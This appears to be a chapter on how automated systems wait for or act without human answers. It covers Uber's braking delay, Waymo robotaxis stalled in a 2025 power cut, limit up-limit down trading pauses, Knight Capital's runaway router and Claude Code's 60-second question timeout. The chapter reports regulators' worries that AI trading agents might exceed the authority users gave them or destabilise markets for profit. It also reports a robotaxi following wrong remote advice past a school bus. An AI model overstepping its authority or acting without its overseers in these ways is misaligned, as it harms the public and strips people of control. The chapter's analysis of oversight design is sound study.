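Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was moving across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

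During the second in which braking was held back, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph. At an average of 41.85 mph, or 18.7 metres per second, it travelled about 19 metres. It had been about 22 metres from the point of impact when the second began, so less than four metres remained when the alert sounded.

According to an account of the crash quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), this alert came too late for the operator to react. Her last-moment steering was probably not a response to the alert. She took the wheel 0.18 seconds after it, which is faster than people normally respond to a sound, and she had already looked up about a second before impact.

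An alert at the start of the second would probably not have prevented this crash, because it would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds to respond. When the system had told her earlier in the trip that it was switching off, she took control three seconds later. That alert was less urgent, but drivers in the takeover studies also needed more than 1.2 seconds on average. The lack of an alert was still a serious design fault, but a useful warning had to come several seconds earlier, when the system was not yet predicting a collision.

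### Would braking at once have helped?

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how Uber's system would have performed without the delay, though the NTSB does not report a simulation of this. The table is based on the assumptions that braking began 1.2 seconds before the actual impact and that Herzberg was still in the car's path when it reached her.

| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
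|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at Uber's limit of 5 m/s² each second | About 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s² each second | About 22 mph |
| Full braking at once, at about 9 m/s² | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The last figure uses the police's estimate of how hard the car could brake on that road. It is optimistic, because brakes take a moment to reach full force and the car covered almost two metres every tenth of a second. Even so, the car lost roughly its last chance to stop during the second in which braking was held back. If full braking had begun only when that second ended, the car would still have hit her at about 36 mph.

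The NTSB's analysis implies that the car's last chance to stop came earlier, about two seconds before impact. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time remaining before impact. This puts the last chance too early, because a car that brakes to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed.

However, removing the delay alone would have changed little. When the second began, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash, so under the other rule the system would still have sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, only a second earlier. To slow the car even to 31 mph, Uber would also have had to let it brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. To give it a real chance of stopping, Uber would have had to raise the braking limits as well.

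There is better evidence about the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

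Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, so prompt, hard braking would probably have made a large difference. These tests do not isolate the effect of Uber's one-second delay.

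### The operator and the other causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch both the road and the driving system. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

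It also named several contributing causes:

- Uber had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators badly and did too little to keep them attentive. The NTSB blamed all of this on an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, and drugs had probably impaired her judgment.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles closely enough.

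Action suppression is not in this list. The NTSB discusses it as one of several design choices that removed layers of protection, and its formal finding criticises the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable. The driving system's earlier errors also took up more time than the delay did. The system took 4.4 seconds from first detecting Herzberg to recognise the emergency, while the car travelled more than 80 metres, so almost no time was left before the crash when the delay began.

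In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to calling the operator the probable cause of the crash and Uber only a contributor. He argues that an operator who had completed the same route 72 times without trouble would inevitably become less vigilant. The NTSB's own evidence partly supports him. The agency says that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

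*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. *What's my role?* (2024) cites an earlier analysis that lists Uber's reliance on long periods of human vigilance among the organisational faults behind the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

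The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, and her inattention was a major cause. But Uber's design depended on her watching at every moment, and the company had little in place to detect when she wasn't. Fortune (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report: "The vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action."

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had shortened the action suppression delay to less than a second, checked the effect, and removed the delay entirely. Shortening a delay in steps like this is a sensible way to find out how much of it a system needs.

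The new system could also brake hard to make a crash it could not prevent less severe, and its braking could build up four times as fast as before. Uber changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and took into account that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the person in that seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, whether or not the car had detected a hazard.

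Uber ran the data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash. Most of that improvement came from recognising her sooner, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing the delay.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. This suggests that the improved system could do without the delay at 25 mph, but it does not show that the 2018 system could have done without it at 45 mph, because Uber had changed the software and lowered the speed at the same time.

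## Waymo's robotaxis: asking remote staff during a city power cut

Uber's test car had an operator in the driver's seat whose only job was to watch it. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so when its software is unsure, it sends a question to staff in an office, who may be helping cars in several cities. On 20 December 2025, so many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco sent questions at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars stood at junctions waiting for answers.

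### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car gets help from remote staff. A car that reaches an unusual arrangement of cones at roadworks might ask which lane is closed. A remote assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car does all the steering and braking, and it may reject the advice.

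In February and March 2026, seven companies gave more detail in their answers to questions from US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars usually stop before requesting help. Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo ruled out remote driving, except with a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Staff had used the tool only in training.

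Waymo's remote assistants wait for a car to contact them rather than watching the cars. A car does this when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the assistant's thinking time, and the car resolves most of its questions itself before the answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

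The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their cars request help from remote staff.

### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars then wait until the assistant responds.

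Waymo's robotaxis asked remote staff before acting and had no limit on how long they would wait for an answer, like the first Friday agents in Electric Elves. By default, a car that got no answer stayed at the junction.

Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told cars to park or return to their depots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars successfully passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That figure presumably counts crossings, since many cars would have passed the same lights.

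Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would therefore not give a failure rate. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

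In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but it is less clear how long the cars stood still first. One caller to the city's complaint line reported waiting almost 15 minutes behind a Waymo that was blocking a bus. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

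SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers trying to get cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had stranded the cars.

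### Why the answers came late

During a power cut, a remote assistant may still answer each question in seconds, as on a normal day, and the delay comes from questions waiting in a queue. The example below uses invented numbers because Waymo does not publish its own.

Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds on average to deal with a request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute, the average wait for a free assistant is

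P / (40 − λ) minutes

where P is the probability that all 20 are busy when a request arrives. A standard formula for queues, known as Erlang C, gives P.

| Requests per minute | Average wait for an assistant | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost none | 30 seconds |
| 36 | 8 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 39 | 52 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 60, after ten minutes | 5 minutes and rising | 5½ minutes and rising |

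Going from 20 requests a minute to 36 adds only eight seconds to the wait, so a team can get close to its limit without much warning. Above 40, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing. At 60 requests a minute it grows by 20 a minute, so 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes. If requests then fall back to 20 a minute, the staff need another ten minutes to clear the backlog. A real queue would grow somewhat more slowly, because a car already waiting doesn't ask again.

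On ordinary days this team would look twice as large as necessary. If cars ask for help independently and average 20 requests a minute, more than 40 arrive in only about one minute in 40,000, or roughly once a month, and the staff soon catch up. During a power cut the requests are no longer independent, because every car in the area meets the same problem.

A power cut may also keep questions from going away on their own. A car that asks about a blocked lane can drive on if the lane clears, but a traffic signal stays dark until the power returns. Suppose four in five questions normally go away before an assistant picks them up. If none did during the power cut, the staff would have five times as much work, even if the cars asked no more often than usual.

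Waiting cars cause further delays by blocking the road. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

### Would a time limit have helped?

Suppose the cars in the illustration had waited two minutes for an answer and then decided for themselves. On an ordinary day, about 98 per cent would have had an answer by then, if handling times vary as the formula assumes. Ten minutes into the surge, none would have, and hundreds of cars would have been deciding without a human's answer at the same time.

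A designer therefore has to choose a default that still works when the whole fleet uses it at once. Treating the junction as a four-way stop could work, since the cars had managed it earlier in the afternoon. Pulling over might not work, because hundreds of cars would need somewhere to park. Neither is safe if a car has good reason to doubt that the junction is clear, so the time limit would suit only routine confirmations.

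The rule from Electric Elves supports the same conclusion, since waiting is less useful when an answer is unlikely to come soon. A car with 200 requests ahead of it has almost no chance of an answer in the next minute. The car cannot detect this from the lack of a reply, but the company can see the queue and could send that information to the car.

### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The timeline gives his view some support, as Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. But the software also contributed, because it required an answer but set no time limit on the wait.

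Waymo has since addressed both problems. A sudden rise in questions about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It told the city it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these changes. In the illustration, 50 per cent more staff would only just keep up with 60 requests a minute, while halving the requests would bring the wait for an answer back to about half a minute. Zoox, a competitor, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available when necessary, which limits the queue whatever the cars are asking about.

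The power-cut setting addresses only one cause of stalling. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in San Francisco in gridlock after a firework display, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Knowing which traffic lights had lost power would not have helped those cars.

### The Cruise crash: a car that should have stayed still

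The power cut does not show that a robotaxi should always carry on when nobody answers. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, owned by General Motors. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the robotaxi stopped at first, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres).

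The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never got it back, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi service.

A car that waits too long at a dark traffic signal holds up traffic, and sometimes an ambulance. After a collision with a person, though, moving too soon can cause a terrible injury within seconds, so staying still until a human has looked is usually the better default, even though a stationary car is itself a hazard. Collisions seldom happen to many cars at once, so these calls are unlikely to create a queue, but they must not wait behind other calls. Waymo sends collisions to a separate team of senior assistants in the United States, which should help if the other assistants are busy with traffic lights.

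Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a suspected collision whether or not remote staff confirm it. The company said an alert asking staff for confirmation should reach them in about a tenth of a second, but that figure does not include the time a person needs to understand the scene. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic without depending on a prompt reply, but it is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is underneath it or in its way.

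A prompt human answer can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

### The rules in 2026

The senator's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. One of its five main findings concerns transmission delays, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays matter a great deal when someone is driving a car remotely, but they are tiny compared with a queue of several minutes for remote staff while a car waits at a junction. The report did not obtain figures for queues.

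Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If officials close off an emergency zone, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The 30-second limit is about a hundredth of the 53 minutes the dispatcher spent on hold. To meet it in the next power cut, a company will need hotline staff who are not also handling a surge of requests from cars.

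The 30-second limit applies when a first responder contacts the company, not when a car asks a remote assistant for help. The DMV sets training and qualification standards for these assistants. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that people need a special permit to drive a car remotely but only a driver's licence to assist it.

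Koopman disputes that distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that supplying even one additional input can make someone a driver. The power cut gives his argument some support. Waymo describes the assistants' input as advice, but a car that would not cross until an assistant replied was in practice waiting for permission.

The Public Utilities Commission has been considering its own rules. Waymo argued in its filing that the power cut raised no safety issue for the commission to address in that rulemaking. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal published in September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not remote assistance. After the July stoppages, San Francisco's mayor asked for tougher state rules. EVwire reports that he wants companies to prove through tests and exercises that they can handle major events before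 they deploy their cars. In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, but *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents* (Price, 2026) gives the reason as cars entering construction zones.

The DMV's new rules also require companies to report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, for how long, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. This should make mass failures easier to see, but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in December ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not be reported.

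## Stock markets: fifteen seconds before a trading halt, and Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Unlike Waymo's cars, which could wait indefinitely at a dark junction, US stock exchanges have a time limit. Under a rule called limit up-limit down, traders have fifteen seconds to correct the price of a share that has moved too fast. If they don't, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. This is a work-first window, but the work is done by everyone trading the share, most of them using computer programs, rather than by one machine.

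### How the fifteen seconds work

A share's best bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, and its best offer is the lowest price a seller will accept. The rule bans trades outside price bands set above and below a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The bands are usually 5 per cent either side for shares in large companies and 10 per cent for most others.

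The LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint agreement that contains the rule, gives the example of a large company's share at $25, with a lower band of $23.75 and an upper band of $26.25. Suppose selling pushes the best offer down to $23.75, while the best bid is $23.70. The bid is below the lower band, so exchanges display it but nobody may sell to that buyer. The share is now in a limit state, and the fifteen seconds begin.

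| Time since the offer reached $23.75 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under 15 seconds | If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers cancel, trading continues |
| 15 seconds | Otherwise, the listing exchange declares a pause, and trading in the share stops on every exchange |
| 5 minutes 15 seconds | The listing exchange reopens trading with an auction, or extends the pause |

The listing exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange, is where the company has its main listing. Its auction collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. If a pause falls in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange skips the reopening and goes to its usual closing procedure.

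A trading program can do a lot in fifteen seconds, but a person has very little time to notice the fall, find out whether there is any news and decide what the share is worth. So programs do most of the correcting, and the five-minute pause is people's first real chance to step in.

Waiting is also fairly safe. The bands stay in force during the limit state, so nobody can sell the share in the example for less than $23.75. Uber's test car, by contrast, kept moving towards the pedestrian throughout its one-second delay.

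If the best bid drops to $23.60 but the best offer is still $23.90, the share is in a straddle state rather than a limit state, so no countdown begins. Buyers and sellers are too far apart to trade normally. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal, but it doesn't have to.

A slow fall can also escape the rule, because the bands follow the price down. Suppose a share loses 1 per cent a minute and trades evenly throughout. Its price will be about 2.5 per cent below the five-minute average, and at most about 3.5 per cent below the reference price, which changes only when the new average differs by at least 1 per cent. The share can therefore lose about a quarter of its value in half an hour without reaching a 5 per cent band. This isn't a fault in the rule, which is meant for sudden jumps.

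### The five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what is now known as the flash crash. The E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies, also fell. Its exchange, CME Group, had a safeguard that stopped trading for five seconds when orders threatened to move the price too far (CME Group, 2010). The steepest part of the fall lasted about three and a half minutes and ended at 1:45:28 pm Chicago time, when the safeguard took effect. Traders used the five seconds to enter, change or cancel orders, and the price then rose.

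CME Group, which was defending its own market, credits the pause with starting the recovery. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts advising the US regulators of futures and shares, also concluded in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that the pause had worked. One episode can't show what the price would have done without it, though the timing suggests that the pause helped.

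The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes after the E-Mini began to recover, and some traded for a penny.

The committee doubted that five seconds would always be enough. Many firms' trading programs had shut themselves down during the crash, and senior staff had to review the situation and restart them by hand, which nobody can do in five seconds. If the price was falling because of real news, the exchange might pause trading again and again with only programs able to respond. The committee recommended considering a second, longer pause if the first failed to attract buyers.

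The committee also noticed that some of the existing time limits were old. If the whole market fell far enough, trading stopped for between half an hour and two hours, based partly on how long the New York Stock Exchange had needed to reopen in 1987. The committee suggested a first halt as short as ten minutes. Since 2013 it has lasted fifteen.

Under a rule that regulators introduced in June 2010, trading in an individual share stopped for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. One mistaken trade could halt trading in a share even if ordinary buyers were ready to trade a second later, and the halt began only after that trade had gone through. The committee therefore proposed starting with a limit state and pausing trading only if buyers or sellers failed to appear within a "relatively short set timeframe", but it did not say how long that should be.

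### Is fifteen seconds the right length?

The new rule began as a trial in April 2013, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made it permanent six years later. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), over 90 per cent of limit states end in under five seconds. A rule that paused trading as soon as a quote reached the band would therefore have caused more than ten times as many pauses.

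That strongly supports having a window, but only weakly supports making it fifteen seconds long. A five-second window would have avoided more than nine in ten of those pauses. The other ten seconds help only the few shares that recover late, and the SEC does not compare different lengths in its order.

The SEC's economists found that the rule reduced brief, extreme price swings compared with the 2010 version, although the result depended on their method. Exchanges also cancelled fewer batches of mistaken trades. Another study found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares. The SEC thought inaccurate reference prices might explain this, because during the study period a share that opened without any trades could start the day with one. Pauses fell sharply once the exchanges corrected the problem.

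Changing the bands can also cause false alarms. They used to be twice as wide for the first fifteen minutes of the day. When they narrowed at 9:45, a quote 7 per cent from the reference price could fall outside the band even though it had been acceptable a moment earlier. An unusual number of pauses occurred at or just after 9:45, some of them without any real volatility.

In 2019 the exchanges removed the extra width. When they replayed past data with the narrower bands, they found that limit states and pauses in the opening minutes could as much as quadruple for ordinary shares. They expected a smaller effect in practice because traders would adjust their quotes to the new bands. This is a fair objection to any replay, including the hospital studies, because a replay assumes people behave as they did before. The SEC accepted the change but asked for an analysis of whether traders had adjusted.

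The two periods have stayed the same through all of these amendments. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), submitted in May, still lists a fifteen-second limit state and a five-minute pause.

### 24 August 2015: 1,278 halts

A rule designed for one share at a time met a much larger problem on 24 August 2015, when New York opened after steep falls in markets around the world. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and can themselves be bought and sold like a share. (An article in The TRADE, *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, assigns all 1,278 to those products.)

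The 327 funds therefore stopped trading an average of about three times each, for a total of at least sixteen minutes per fund. A fund would reopen at a poor price, hit a price band again and pause again.

The trouble arose partly because safeguards had delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth when the shares it held weren't trading. But this can't be the full explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile, even though Nasdaq's shares had all opened on time.

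Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared the 302 exchange-traded funds that paused with the 1,267 that did not. Trading volume had jumped just as the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell pulled back. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. The halts were correlated, like the questions from Waymo's cars during the power cut. Fifteen seconds is little help when the traders who might correct prices have withdrawn from hundreds of funds.

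The exchanges kept the fifteen-second period but changed how trading reopens after a pause. Since November 2017, no exchange may resume trading in a paused share until the listing exchange has held its auction, which brings buyers and sellers together in one place. If the orders don't match at a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range step by step. The new procedure worked during a volatile February in 2018, but when the rule became permanent, there had not been another morning like that of August 2015 to test it.

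### Do the bands attract prices?

A limit may also cause the event it is meant to prevent. If traders expect a halt, those who want to sell may rush to sell before it, pushing the price to the band. Economists call this the magnet effect. The opposite is also possible: a cooling-off effect, in which traders become more cautious as the price nears the limit.

The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from Asian markets. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) describes two studies of the Taiwan Stock Exchange. One followed 345 shares at five-minute intervals and found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one. The other used transactions in 439 shares and found the effect at both limits. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) covers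 Chinese studies, including one that found a magnet effect at the upper limit and a cooling-off effect at the lower.

These results may not carry over to the United States. Chinese exchanges fix the limit for the whole day, commonly at 10 per cent, so a seller who doesn't trade before the price reaches it may have to wait until the next day. The American bands move every few minutes and a pause is usually short, so traders have less reason to rush.

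### Knight Capital: a fault with no time limit

Limit up-limit down restricts the prices at which shares can trade, but it doesn't restrict the firms whose programs send the orders. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had no rule of its own for how long a malfunctioning program could run, and on 1 August 2012 one ran for about 45 minutes.

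The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, the firm began installing new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

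That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. An order carrying that switch would work properly on seven servers, but on the eighth it would start Power Peg, which would keep trading after the order was complete.

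| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 am | Knight's systems begin sending staff automatic emails that name the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 am | Staff have received 97 of these emails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without end |
| Soon after the opening | Senior staff see large positions building up in an internal account |
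| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the fault while the router keeps trading, and one of their repairs spreads it |

The emails gave Knight 89 minutes' warning, arriving about once a minute, and were in effect a call for human help. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff didn't normally read them, and nobody had been given the job of responding.

The repair failed because the technicians misjudged which servers were at fault. They removed the new code from the seven that were working correctly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss followed from this mistake. Knight attempted the repair while the system was still trading. Disconnecting it first would have made the mistake harmless, but the firm had given its technicians no guidance on when to do so.

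### The cost of each minute

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for each second of the 45 minutes.

If the loss had built up evenly, stopping sooner would have saved most of it.

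| Router stopped after | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | $2.6 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

The early figures are probably too high, because a small unwanted position is easier to sell without moving the price. Stopping also has a cost, because customers' genuine orders go unfilled while the router is off. That cost would have had to exceed $10 million a minute to justify leaving it on.

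Knight had a suitable limit, a $2 million cap on the account where the positions piled up. At the average rate, the router would have passed it in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The screen staff used to monitor positions didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups had one that stopped some strategies when losses grew too large.

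The market's safeguards couldn't make up for this. Limit up-limit down had not yet started, and the 2010 pauses applied only from 9:45, a third of the way through the 45 minutes. Those pauses also required a large move in a single stock. The SEC identifies 37 companies whose share price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. In most of the 154 stocks, Knight could lose money without moving the price that far.

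### Limits on firms' own programs

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, or if it looks like a mistake or a duplicate. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

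The rule sets its limit in money rather than seconds, so a program that loses money faster reaches the limit sooner, even if nobody is watching. The weakness is that the firm chooses the limit. A generous one allows a lot of harm, and a limit on total exposure may not stop a faulty program that makes thousands of small, bad trades and closes each position immediately.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms to monitor their trading algorithms in real time. Their systems must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders.

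At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in the five seconds before an alert, and another $51 million if the response had then taken five minutes. Cancelling outstanding orders doesn't undo completed trades. Late information was less of a problem for Knight than the failure of people who had the information to stop the router.

Another part of the European regulation addresses this more directly by requiring firms to cap the number of times a trading strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches the cap set by the firm, the system switches it off, and if staff do nothing, it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a cap could have ended Knight's loop within seconds, provided it was outside the faulty code. Power Peg's own counter no longer worked after Knight moved it.

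### AI agents that trade

Existing rules for trading programs also apply to AI agents, because the rules cover what a firm sends to the market, whatever software produced it. In 2025 regulators began to describe how agents might be different. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April that AI systems trained on similar data could take similar positions and make a shock worse. It also said that a system trading with considerable autonomy might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

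FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed AI agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. Its concerns included agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and reasoning that is hard to reconstruct afterwards. It suggested that brokers decide where a person should be involved, track what agents do and restrict the actions agents can take.

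Neither body proposed a specific time limit, and the Bank's second concern would be hard to address with one. Knight's router sent so many orders that a simple counter could have caught it. But an agent that made a market less stable for its own profit might never reach a limit on exposure, speed or repetition, so a clock triggered by those limits would never start.

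## Coding agents that stop waiting for an answer after sixty seconds

A coding agent can sit idle all night waiting for an answer its user could have given in seconds. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to solve this by having its coding agent, Claude Code, carry on without the user if a question went unanswered for sixty seconds. Anthropic reversed the change within days.

In its documentation, Anthropic distinguishes two situations in which Claude Code pauses for its user. It may need permission for an action, such as deleting files, or information, such as which database to use for a new project. When it needs information, it shows a multiple-choice question through a tool called AskUserQuestion. The timer applied only to these questions. If the user didn't answer within one minute, Claude Code continued without an answer, a rule written as H(1)A in the notation of Electric Elves.

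### What version 2.1.198 did

Anthropic released version 2.1.198 on 1 July. The developer Olaf Alders later examined the program's code and published a long analysis. The nocode.tech article *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* summarises it.

| Time since the question appeared | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 40 seconds | The question looked like any other, with no sign of a timer |
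| 40 to 60 seconds | A countdown was visible |
| 60 seconds | The agent stopped waiting and continued |

After sixty seconds without a reply, the model was told that nobody had responded and that the user might be away. The message ended, "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The instruction was the same whether the model's question concerned a file name or a live database.

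If a user answered one part of a multi-part question and then stepped away, the program submitted that answer and the model guessed the rest. A partial answer can mislead the model, because people sometimes change their first choice after reading the last part.

Permission prompts and requests to approve a plan had no timer, so the agent still needed whatever permissions its user had required. The nocode.tech headline, which describes Claude Code as approving actions, therefore overstates the change.

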